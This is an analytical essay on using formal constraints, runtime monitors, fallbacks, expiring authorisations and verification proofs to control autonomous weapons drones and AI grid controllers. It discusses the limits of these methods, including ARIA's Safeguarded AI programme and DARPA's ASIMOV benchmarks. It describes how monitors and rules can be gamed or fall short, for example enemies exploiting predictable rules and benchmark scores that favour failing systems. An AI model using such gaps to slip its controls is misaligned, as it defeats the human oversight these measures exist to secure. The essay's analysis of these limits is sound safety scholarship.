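| Loiter | The camera sees something unfamiliar and the operator can answer | The position is false, since a 10 m/s wind could carry the drone 3 km in five minutes | About 5 minutes of patrol |
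| Return | The link is down or fuel is low | The position is false or the corridor is blocked | About 25 minutes: 5 in the air and 20 on the ground |
| Land at once | The engine or flight controls are failing | People are below, or enemies could reach the weapon | The rest of the mission, and perhaps the drone |

Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is true, *B* the harm that the fallback prevents if it is, and *C* the cost of the fallback if it is not. The fallback is worthwhile when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or

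*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If the harm that locking the weapon might prevent is 99 times the harm of a missed opportunity, the drone should lock its weapon whenever the alarm has more than a 1% chance of being true. If landing at once would prevent only three times the harm it causes, the drone should land only when that chance is above 25%. Between 1% and 25%, it should therefore lock its weapon and keep flying. The sizes of the harm prevented (*B*) and the harm caused (*C*) are partly value judgements, so a person with authority should set them before the flight.

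The best choice depends on the phase of the mission. On the way out, the drone can turn back. On patrol, it might loiter while it waits for an answer, but if the link is down, the fourth order requires it to be returning by second 70. After it releases a missile that needs guidance, turning away could send the missile astray, so it should first finish guiding the missile or steer it to a safe spot.

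Two faults at once can rule out the obvious fallback of flying home. Suppose the link is down and the satellite position is false. If the drone flies home for 150 seconds by compass and airspeed alone, a 10 m/s crosswind will push it 1.5 km sideways, well outside a 1 km wide corridor. The planner could prepare for this by marking landing sites inside the box, on open ground that the drone's camera can recognise.

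### Choosing a fallback for the grid

Take the earlier line with a limit of 100 MW that has to carry 120 MW after its neighbour fails. It can run at this loading for up to 15 minutes. If a monitor reports that the learned controller may be unreliable, the grid has these options:

- **Hold:** freeze the controller's last settings. If the alarm is false, this wastes some fuel. If it is true, holding uses up the 15 minutes without relieving the line.
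- **Shed load:** disconnect 20 MW of demand. A false alarm that lasts half an hour leaves about 20,000 homes without power, assuming that each uses 1 kW.
- **Hand over:** give control to a conventional program or to staff. A false alarm costs attention and perhaps a less efficient plan, and frequent false alarms teach staff to respond slowly.

These options work better in sequence. The system can hold and call staff immediately, and let a conventional program start extra generation in the city. If the line is still overloaded after 12 minutes, it sheds load automatically:

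G (H≤12 (ρ > 1) → shed).

This leaves three minutes for the switching, and customers lose power only if the cheaper measures fail.

The Iberian blackout shows the danger of having one fallback for every emergency. Automatic load shedding worked as designed in Spain and Portugal, but its designers had planned for a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency. Disconnecting customers can worsen a different problem, excess voltage, because lightly loaded lines push the voltage up. It can even worsen a shortage. If a district uses 5 MW and its rooftop solar panels produce 8 MW, the grid loses 3 MW when the district is disconnected. The investigators therefore recommend schemes that leave districts connected while they are exporting power.

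### When the rules are silent

A drone constrained by temporal-logic formulas is allowed to do anything the formulas don't rule out. If nobody has written a rule about dropping flares over a village, the drone is allowed to do it. The alternative is to list the permitted actions and forbid everything else. For weapons, forbidding unlisted actions is the safer default because the drone can always hold fire.

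Prohibiting an action can also cause harm when equipment has to keep a service running. The associations complained that Spanish renewable plants had a useful capability they were not allowed to use. A grid specification might therefore permit a plant to absorb reactive power whenever the voltage is too high, unless an operator forbids it.

The same question arises when a signal is missing. The Patriot rule treated a missing IFF reply as evidence that an aircraft was hostile, although a broken transmitter, missing codes or a blocked signal can also prevent a reply. An engineer can avoid this mistake by giving predicates such as "hostile" a third value, "unknown", and specifying what the system does with it. When the value is "unknown", the patrol drone should hold fire and a railway signal should stay red.

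### Letting authority lapse

An authorisation that expires limits how long a system can act on an outdated decision. The commander's approval in the naval pirate mission never expired, whereas the patrol drone's authorisations last 120 seconds. Even that may be too long, because a bus travelling at 15 metres per second covers 1.8 km in two minutes. For a target near a road, the officer might set a limit of 20 seconds.

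The same idea can apply to the whole flight. If the operator has to renew the drone's authority to keep its weapon armed every ten minutes, the rule is

G (armed → O≤600 renewed).

If a drone's authority to fire lapses unless an operator renews it, an enemy who jams the link can disarm the drone by waiting, but cannot make it fire. Renewals also take people's time. Forty drones that each request renewal nine times in 90 minutes produce 360 requests, or one every 15 seconds, which is too many for an operator to consider properly. Letting one renewal cover several drones would help if they share the same orders and conditions.

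A grid controller's authority must lapse to something that can run the grid. If staff don't renew a learned controller's authority each hour, a conventional program should take over automatically:

G (not (O≤60 renewed) → conventional),

with time in minutes. The conventional program has to be running and ready at all times, which costs money but also gives staff a plan to compare with the learned controller's.

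### Changing a constraint during a mission

On 3 October 2016, five days after the blackout, AEMO changed its constraints while the power system kept running. It reclassified the simultaneous loss of several wind farms as a credible event and added an equation that limited their output. It removed the limit once the farms had new settings. The change had a named authority and a condition for ending it, as any mid-mission amendment should.

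Suppose the patrol drone's commander wants to extend the box 2 km to the east after 40 minutes. The operator may tighten a limit, but only the authority that set it, or a higher one, may loosen it. Before the new box takes effect, software should:

1. Verify the sender's identity and authority.
2. Confirm that the new edges are within a range that engineers have already analysed.
3. Check the new box against the drone's other orders, its neighbours' boxes and the fuel it needs to get home.
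4. Confirm that the fallback controller could keep the drone inside the new limits from its present position, speed and heading.
5. Update the planner, monitor and fallback controller together, and log the change.

These checks can be quick if the amendment changes only numbers. The proof about turning distance used symbols instead of specific numbers, so it holds for an edge at 12 km as well as at 10 km. If the commander wants a new kind of rule, engineers have to repeat the checks for conflicts and loopholes, and the change should normally wait until the next flight.

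Tightening a limit can also make a violation unavoidable. Suppose the commander moves the eastern edge in from 10 km to 8 km because friendly troops have arrived there. The drone is at 7.8 km, flying east at 40 metres per second. It needs 318 metres to turn, even in still air, but has only 200. The software should start the turn immediately and give the drone a deadline for getting back inside the new box. The ban on firing into the excluded strip can take effect at once, because the drone doesn't need to turn to hold fire.

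## Whether formal constraints can cover unanticipated situations

Monitors, expiring permissions and mid-mission amendments reduce the number of situations in which a system has no suitable rule. Lawyers, philosophers and engineers disagree about whether such methods can ever be enough. Some hold that certain decisions must wait until a person can see the actual situation, while others think people can set adequate limits in advance, even for events they haven't imagined.

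### Coverage, recognition and rightness

Suppose the patrol drone may attack military lorries and no other vehicles. A charity has bought an old army lorry, still painted green, to deliver food. The rule has a gap in coverage because its wording doesn't settle whether this is a military lorry. If mud hides the markings of a civilian fuel tanker and the drone's software takes it for an army vehicle, the rule is clear but the software has failed to recognise the tanker. In a third case, an army lorry is carrying a family away from the shelling. The software identifies the lorry correctly and the rule permits an attack, but the attack would be wrong.

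These problems need different remedies, though people often group them under the complaint that "the rules didn't cover it". A better camera would help with the tanker and a more precise definition would help with the charity's lorry, but neither would protect the family.

### Open texture

The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that most words for things in the world have "open texture". He imagined a creature that looks and behaves like a cat but grows to a gigantic size, and a metal that passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation. Our definitions of "cat" and "gold" don't settle these cases because nobody thought to provide for them. Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness, which we can reduce by defining a word more strictly. However strict the definition, a case may still turn up that we didn't foresee.

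The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart applied the idea to law. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly excludes a family car, but it is unclear whether it excludes a child's electric toy car. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart gave two reasons why lawmakers cannot prevent such cases. They don't know what combinations of facts will arise, and so they haven't fully decided what they want. Someone who banned vehicles to keep the park quiet may never have weighed quiet against a child's pleasure in a toy.

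The drone's fifth order, which forbids attacks with excessive civilian harm, has the same problem. Suppose a military lorry is carrying chlorine to a town's waterworks, with no civilians nearby. If the drone destroys the lorry, people may fall ill weeks later from untreated water. The commander may never have considered whether such illness counts as expected harm from the attack, and more information about the lorry would not answer that question.

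A formal predicate always gives an answer, so formalising a rule removes the gap in coverage. A drone required to stay inside a defined box, for example, is either inside it or not. Hart warned that whoever fixes a rule's meaning in advance to gain this kind of certainty decides future cases blindly. If the box has no ceiling, a drone that climbs into the path of an airliner still counts as inside it. The formula covers this case but gives the wrong answer, and no check on the formula alone will reveal the error.

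On a power grid, open texture (uncertainty about whether a term covers an unforeseen case) matters little for numerical limits, because engineers agree on the definitions of units such as the ampere. It matters more for the rule that vital sites lose power last. If a flood turns a sports hall into an emergency hospital, the hall won't be in the operator's register of vital sites, so a controller that has to cut 20 MW of demand will treat it like any other sports hall.

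### The qualification problem

In the 1970s John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described a related difficulty that he called the qualification problem. A program that plans a river crossing might use the rule "a boat can carry people across". The rule works only if the boat does not leak, the oars are not missing or broken, and nothing is blocking the river. However long this list of conditions becomes, someone can add another.

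His remedy was to let a program assume that nothing is abnormal unless it has information to the contrary. A rule for the drone might become

G (release → (authorised and not abnormal)),

with "abnormal" false by default. This is a sensible way to cross a river, but it would let the drone fire whenever it had failed to notice something odd. For a weapon, the default should be reversed, so that the drone may fire only with positive evidence that the situation is normal, such as a match between the scene and the picture the officer approved. A grid controller cannot wait for such evidence because demand keeps changing in the meantime. It has to trust its model of the network until a meter reading contradicts it, much as McCarthy proposed.

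Software can help people find exceptions. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes an automatic process that starts from a rule for robots, generates a situation that challenges it, and uses the resulting yes-or-no question to write a more general version of the rule. A thousand generated situations would probably expose many gaps in the drone's orders, and would cost far less than a thousand flights. But the process finds only exceptions that a language model can generate, and someone has to check that each amendment improves the rule and doesn't create a new loophole.

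### Whether anyone can codify proportionality

The most prominent dispute concerns the law behind the drone's fifth order. Noel Sharkey, the roboticist who criticised Arkin's ethical governor, distinguishes an easy proportionality problem from a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon and aim point that will do the least harm to civilians, which software already helps with. The hard problem is deciding whether the military advantage justifies the harm at all. Sharkey argues that military advantage and civilian harm have no common unit of measurement.

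The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that the laws of war assume a person will interpret them, weigh the lives at stake and take responsibility for the decision. On this view, a calculation would not be the judgement the law requires even if it always matched a wise officer's answer. Test results could not refute this objection, because it concerns who ought to decide rather than how accurate the decisions are.

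The International Committee of the Red Cross also holds that the legal duties fall on people, who have to judge each attack in its context. In 2021 it called for bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits like those in the United Nations drafts mentioned earlier. It therefore supports using formal constraints alongside human judgement, but objects to using them in its place.

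Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons cannot understand subtle clues to human intentions. A person walking towards a checkpoint with one hand raised might be surrendering, waving or preparing to throw something. Because this objection is about recognition, it could weaken as software improves, unlike Asaro's.

Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two American experts on military law, answered the critics in 2013 by arguing that humans don't have to exercise judgement at the moment of attack. A commander can set conservative limits beforehand on the expected civilian harm acceptable for each kind of target, and change them as the fighting develops. Armed forces already use standard procedures to estimate civilian harm before a strike, and a machine could run a similar estimate.

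For the patrol drone's 90-minute flight, the commander might allow no expected civilian deaths in an attack on a supply lorry, and at most two in an attack on a missile launcher that is about to fire. These separate limits are better than the single allowance of two deaths considered earlier because they distinguish a valuable target from an unimportant one. They also answer part of Sharkey's objection, since the commander has already compared lives with military advantage and the machine does not have to.

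But the commander's comparison can go out of date. If the two sides agree a ceasefire 40 minutes into the flight, destroying the launcher may no longer bring any advantage, and two deaths would then be excessive. The drone's other orders give some protection here, because an operator with a working link can cancel the authorisation and a drone without a link cannot fire. They don't protect against the danger from the chlorine lorry, because an estimate that counts only people near the explosion would put the expected harm at zero.

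Schmitt and Thurnher accept that people must make the value judgement, and the Red Cross accepts limits that people set in advance. They differ mainly over how long, and over how wide an area, an earlier judgement stays valid. A judgement about an isolated radar station in the desert might stay valid for hours, but for a lorry in a market town, even the drone's 120 seconds could be too long.

### Opponents who look for gaps

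Unforeseen cases can arise by chance, but an enemy can also create them deliberately, which undermines guarantees based on statistics. Suppose testers have shown that the drone's classifier makes a certain mistake only once in 20,000 encounters. If an enemy discovers a paint pattern that causes the mistake and puts that pattern on every vehicle, the error rate could approach 100%.

An enemy can exploit cautious rules too. If the drone never attacks within 200 metres of a civilian, an enemy who learns of the rule can park every launcher beside a block of flats. The drone still complies with its fifth order, but the rule now protects the launchers and gives the enemy a reason to endanger the residents. A human officer can adapt to the tactic, although the officer's choice may be terrible.

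The N-1 rule protects a power grid against the loss of any one element, which is a reasonable precaution against lightning. But a saboteur who knows the network can pick the two lines whose joint loss would do the most damage. Operators could plan for every pair of failures, but a network with 1,000 elements has 499,500 pairs, and a saboteur could still attack three lines at once.

Physical limits on what a machine can do are more reliable in unanticipated situations than rules about what it should decide. An enemy may trick a drone that carries one missile into choosing the wrong target, but cannot make it fire a second.

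### Constraints that don't list situations

The critics' arguments are strongest against rules that try to list every situation. The box order lists none, and it limits the drone's position whether the drone encounters lorries, refugees or a ceasefire. To keep the drone inside the box, engineers have to anticipate only the events that could affect its position or its estimate of that position, such as wind, engine trouble and false satellite signals. There are still many of these, but far fewer than all the events that could happen in 60 km² of countryside.

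Engineers can partly apply this approach to the fifth order. If the drone carries one missile that is lethal within 15 metres, it cannot directly kill more people than are within 15 metres of a single point. The planner could also draw the box so that it contains no villages. These limits cap the harm without requiring a definition of "excessive". They don't fully satisfy the order, because killing one civilian to destroy an empty lorry may still be excessive.

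A prohibition by default goes further. Write "listed" for the cases in which someone has expressly permitted an attack:

G (release → listed).

The rule now covers every case, because the drone holds fire in any case that is not listed. The charity's lorry is safe if the list includes only vehicles that the operator has confirmed to be in enemy use. However, the drone may still mistake an unlisted vehicle for a listed one. The list itself may also be wrong, since someone might have listed army lorries without thinking of the family on board.

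The argument also assumes that holding fire is safe. The drone itself does no harm by holding fire, but if it is protecting a convoy, soldiers may die because an unfamiliar threat wasn't on the list. A commander can reasonably accept that risk to protect civilians, but should not describe it as zero.

The argument fails when the grid has no safe action. In the earlier example, a line with a limit of 100 MW must carry 120 MW. If the city's spare generator is out of order, the controller can only disconnect customers or leave the line overloaded. If it may not do anything unlisted, it will do nothing, and the line will eventually fail and black out the city. A cap on its actions can be just as harmful. An engineer might forbid it to disconnect more than 20 MW to limit the damage from a faulty decision, but an unforeseen emergency may require it to disconnect 50 MW.

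A ranked rulebook gives an answer even here, for example by putting hospitals first, then minutes of overload, then homes without power. Because the list of actions is finite, at least one is always best, so this rulebook has no gaps in coverage either. But its answer may still be wrong. If the emergency hospital is missing from the register, the controller could cut off the sports hall housing it and still count no hospitals as disconnected.

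Complete coverage is therefore easier to achieve than the critics suggest. Engineers can measure and reduce recognition errors. But coverage is less useful than the defenders hope, because no proof or test of compliance can show whether a rule gives the right answer in a case its writers never imagined.

Schwarz (2026) argues in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* that we should start by asking whether what we are doing now is likely to lead to a more violent future, not how to make weapons legally compliant. A drone could obey all five orders perfectly and still make governments more willing to go to war, which no constraint on an individual drone could prevent.

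### The comparison with people

Defenders of formal constraints reply that human judgement fails too. On 3 October 2015, an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The hospital was on the US military's no-strike list. According to the military's inquiry, the crew had taken off without the list and mistook the hospital for a nearby building that the Taliban had seized. Headquarters received the target's coordinates shortly before the attack, but nobody there noticed that they matched the hospital's.

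The gunship crew faced an unexpected situation, with an early take-off and failing communications, but a simple formal rule would have covered it. A program could have compared the coordinates with the list in a fraction of a second. The case supports giving people an automatic check, but it doesn't show that a machine would have judged the rest of the situation better than the crew did.

People also disagree about proportionality. In a study published in 2020, the Israeli philosopher Daniel Statman and colleagues presented hypothetical attacks to military officers and academic experts, and the experts differed widely on how many civilian deaths would be proportionate. Defenders can fairly say this shows that human judgement is not a single standard for machines to fall short of, but it also makes a machine harder to test, because testers have no agreed answers to compare its decisions with.

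Average error rates aren't enough for a fair comparison. Suppose 40 human crews each have a 2% chance of misjudging an unfamiliar situation, independently of one another, while 40 identical drones have a 1% chance of all misjudging it together. The drones make half as many mistakes on average. But ten crews will almost never misjudge the same situation, whereas all 40 drones will misjudge one situation in a hundred. A commander who can recover from one mistake but not from 40 might prefer the crews.

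Some grid failures unfold within a few seconds, too fast for anyone to respond. A learned controller for these failures should therefore be compared with the fixed relays and load-shedding schemes it would replace, rather than with people, on how well it handles unfamiliar failures.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

In May 2024 David Dalrymple and a group of well-known computer scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Sanjit Seshia, published *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They propose that powerful AI systems should come with quantitative guarantees, which need three components:

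- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain;
- a **safety specification**, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a **verifier**, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Like the arrangement Seshia and colleagues described in 2016, this one has a property to verify, a system model and an environment model, but its environment model is far more ambitious. It would use probabilities where there is evidence for them, and elsewhere the guarantee would have to hold for a whole range of possibilities.

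The specification can also set a limit on harm instead of listing dangerous situations. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, a British research programme's plan from May 2026, suggests limiting how much more likely harm may be than if the system did nothing. One way to write this is

P(harm if the system acts) − P(harm if it does nothing) ≤ ε,

where ε is a small number that people choose. For the patrol drone, doing nothing means holding fire, so the harm it would cause by doing nothing is close to zero and the bound is strict. For the overloaded grid the bound is much too generous. Suppose doing nothing leads to a blackout with probability 0.6. A poor controller that causes a blackout with probability 0.5 would pass, even if a conventional program could reduce the figure to 0.02. On a grid, the conventional program would be a better baseline than inaction.

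Andrew Dickson, a software engineer, set out the main objections in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* later in 2024. He argued that a proof is about symbols and applies to the physical world only as far as the model matches it. The threats that worry people most, such as engineered diseases, involve systems too complex to model in enough detail. Even with a perfect model, engineers would need precise measurements of the starting conditions, which they usually can't obtain. He also doubted that guarantees about physical systems could be supplied with a product, as they can with software. A customer can rerun a proof about a program, but somebody has to inspect a machine to confirm that it still matches its model.

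Supporters reply that the world model doesn't have to be perfect, because it can include its own uncertainty and engineers can choose designs that are easy to analyse. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal, responded to Dickson that engineers cannot prevent every physical failure but can limit how likely failures are and how much damage they do. Software can also compare incoming observations with the world model, and a backup controller can take over when the two don't match. Ammann includes this kind of monitoring in the British programme's plans.

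These replies are convincing for the drone's box. A model with a range of winds and turning rates is crude, but it gives a useful guarantee, and proofs about aircraft collision avoidance have worked in a similar way. Dickson's objections are much stronger for the fifth order, where the world model would have to predict where people will be, what they depend on and how an enemy will respond. A model that allowed for every possibility would rule out nearly every attack, but an unforeseen event could fall outside a narrower one. Engineers would still need to anticipate situations under the proposal, but they would have to write down what they had anticipated, which at least lets other people look for omissions.

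Ammann acknowledges that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions. She also lists as an open problem how someone who didn't produce a proof can know that it applies to the system in front of them. This problem is close to Dickson's point about inspection.

### How ARIA's programme changed course

The largest public attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). As programme director, Dalrymple (2024) set out the original plan in *Safeguarded AI*. The programme would build a "gatekeeper", an AI workflow that produces systems with verified safety guarantees, and try it in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. Successful demonstrations were meant to help persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

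In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the programme's machine-learning strand, which would have given £18 million to one non-profit. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He thought that many of the abilities the strand was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway, and that the selection process would probably have ended without a winner. The programme would instead concentrate on mathematical tools that any AI model could use. His leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between infrastructure sites, such as parts of a power grid.

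The following year ARIA also dropped the planned second phase of its work on physical systems. In a notice on its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, ARIA again cited the speed of AI progress. The original plan had depended on the possibility that companies would not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA now considered that hypothesis false. First-phase projects would continue to their scheduled end. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann replaced him as director.

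Ammann's May 2026 plan moves the £18 million to the mathematical tools and makes cybersecurity the first area of application. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient instead.

ARIA does not give a failure to model the physical world as a reason for the change, so the change is not evidence that Dickson was right. But the cancelled phase would have tested his objections, which are weaker in cybersecurity. The funding call of 20 May, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), argues that attacks made purely by sending data to a computer have a bounded range of targets. If engineers can specify everything a program may do and prove that it does nothing else, an attacker has no vulnerability left to find. This resembles the argument from the drone's box, because the proof covers attacks that nobody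 has thought of.

The argument in the same document does not cover deception of staff, incorrect settings, tampering by suppliers or physical leaks of information. The document estimates that purely digital attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so most of the cost comes through routes that the proofs would not cover. ARIA also accepts that a specification may be incomplete and that an assumption may fail in use. It therefore planned to pay three to six teams to build verified software in eight-week cycles, and an independent team to spend one week of each cycle trying to break it.

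AI could greatly reduce the work needed for such proofs. According to the call, verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. In a recent test with more than 12,000 specifications, language models wrote programs with valid proofs for 27% to 82% of tasks, depending on the programming language. The models were given the specifications, but for the drone's fifth order, writing the specification is the hard part. In early December 2026, ARIA was accepting further proposals and had not yet announced the teams from the May call.

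### DARPA's attempt to measure ethical difficulty

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is asking whether testers can measure how ethically difficult a situation is and how well a weapon handles it. *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) invited proposals for two 12-month phases of research, and DARPA awarded seven contracts. The programme does not develop autonomous systems itself, according to DARPA's *ASIMOV* page. "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible," the programme's manager, T.J. Klausutis, said in a DARPA announcement (2024).

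The call sets targets for a benchmark's coverage and repeatability. Coverage is the share of test scenarios the benchmark can assess accurately, and its target rises from 80% in the first phase to 95% in the second. Repeatability is the share of trials in which the benchmark gives the correct level despite small changes to a scenario, and its target rises from 68% to 95% over the same phases. If 50 near-identical scenarios should get the same score and only 30 do, repeatability is 60%.

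These are sensible targets for a measuring instrument, but they don't show how well it handles unforeseen situations. DARPA expects its user community to identify more than 100 conditions. Coverage is a percentage of the cases somebody has specified, so a benchmark could reach 95% without including anything like the chlorine lorry.

One of the contractors is the software company Kitware, whose contract is worth $3.9 million, according to Kitware (2024). *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), a DARPA-funded paper with several Kitware co-authors, breaks the Pentagon's five principles for responsible AI down into 135 observable items. Each item has a table that rates the difficulty of different conditions on a scale up to 100. For detecting vehicles, the conditions are time of day, rain, fog and altitude. A test gets the rating of its easiest condition, so that a success certifies only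 the minimum. If light rain rates 20 and the time of day rates more than 60, the test rates 20.

Calling this difficulty "ethical" is questionable, since fog makes a lorry harder to see but does not make it ethically harder to decide whether to attack it. DARPA states in its call that it aims to understand how weapons reason about ethics, not how well they detect objects. The paper's main experiment comes closer to that aim because it varies the number of civilians and their distance from the target.

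The scoring can also mislead. In the paper's worked example, a system passes three items with difficulties of 30, 80 and 50, and scores 30, the lowest of the three. In a second run it fails the easiest item. The method ignores failures when it takes the minimum, so the second run scores 50 and the average of the two runs is 40. A separate "confidence" figure falls from 100% to 83%. A system that passed everything twice would average only 30, so anyone who compared scores without looking at confidence would prefer the system that failed an item.

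Diller and colleagues tested a simulated drone that searched for targets such as mobile radars, using a benchmark of 215 different set-ups. The drone identified objects well and usually completed its mission, but it often marked targets that were close to bystanders, even in easy conditions. The researchers conclude that it should not operate where civilians are likely to be present. The conditions they describe for engaging a target cover only how certain the identification is, which may explain this fault. The benchmark exposed the omission because its designers had included bystanders in the tests, and it could not have exposed the omission of something they had also left out.

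Another contractor, the University of New South Wales, works on ASIMOV with Arizona State University, according to UNSW (2025). Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, a paper from the university with Pentagon funding, ask how a simulation should combine several ethical measurements into one score. They assume that somebody has already solved the problem of designing the measurements. Their example compares two scenarios for an autonomous weapon, with average scores for protecting friendly forces and for proportionality:

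| | Protecting forces | Proportionality | Total, weights from simulation alone | Total, weights that also use an expert's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 15 | 4 | 9.94 | 4.77 |
| Scenario 2 | 8 | 10 | 8.92 | 9.86 |

A higher total means that the scenario is more suitable for the weapon. With weights of 0.54 and 0.46 from the simulation, scenario 1 scores higher. When the method also uses an expert's estimates, the weights become 0.07 and 0.93, and scenario 2 scores higher. Akay and colleagues take this as a sign of how important human judgement is. However, their formula gives proportionality more weight because the expert's estimates for it differ more from the simulation's, not because the expert considers it important. If the expert had agreed exactly with the simulation about proportionality, the weight of proportionality would have been zero.

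The paper also suggests giving casualties less weight if they are high in every scenario, because they then don't help to choose between scenarios. That may be reasonable for ranking options, but the drone's fifth order can require the commander to reject every option. The researchers add that an autonomous weapon could use the same method to decide whether to fire, with or without human estimates. They leave measuring proportionality to future work.
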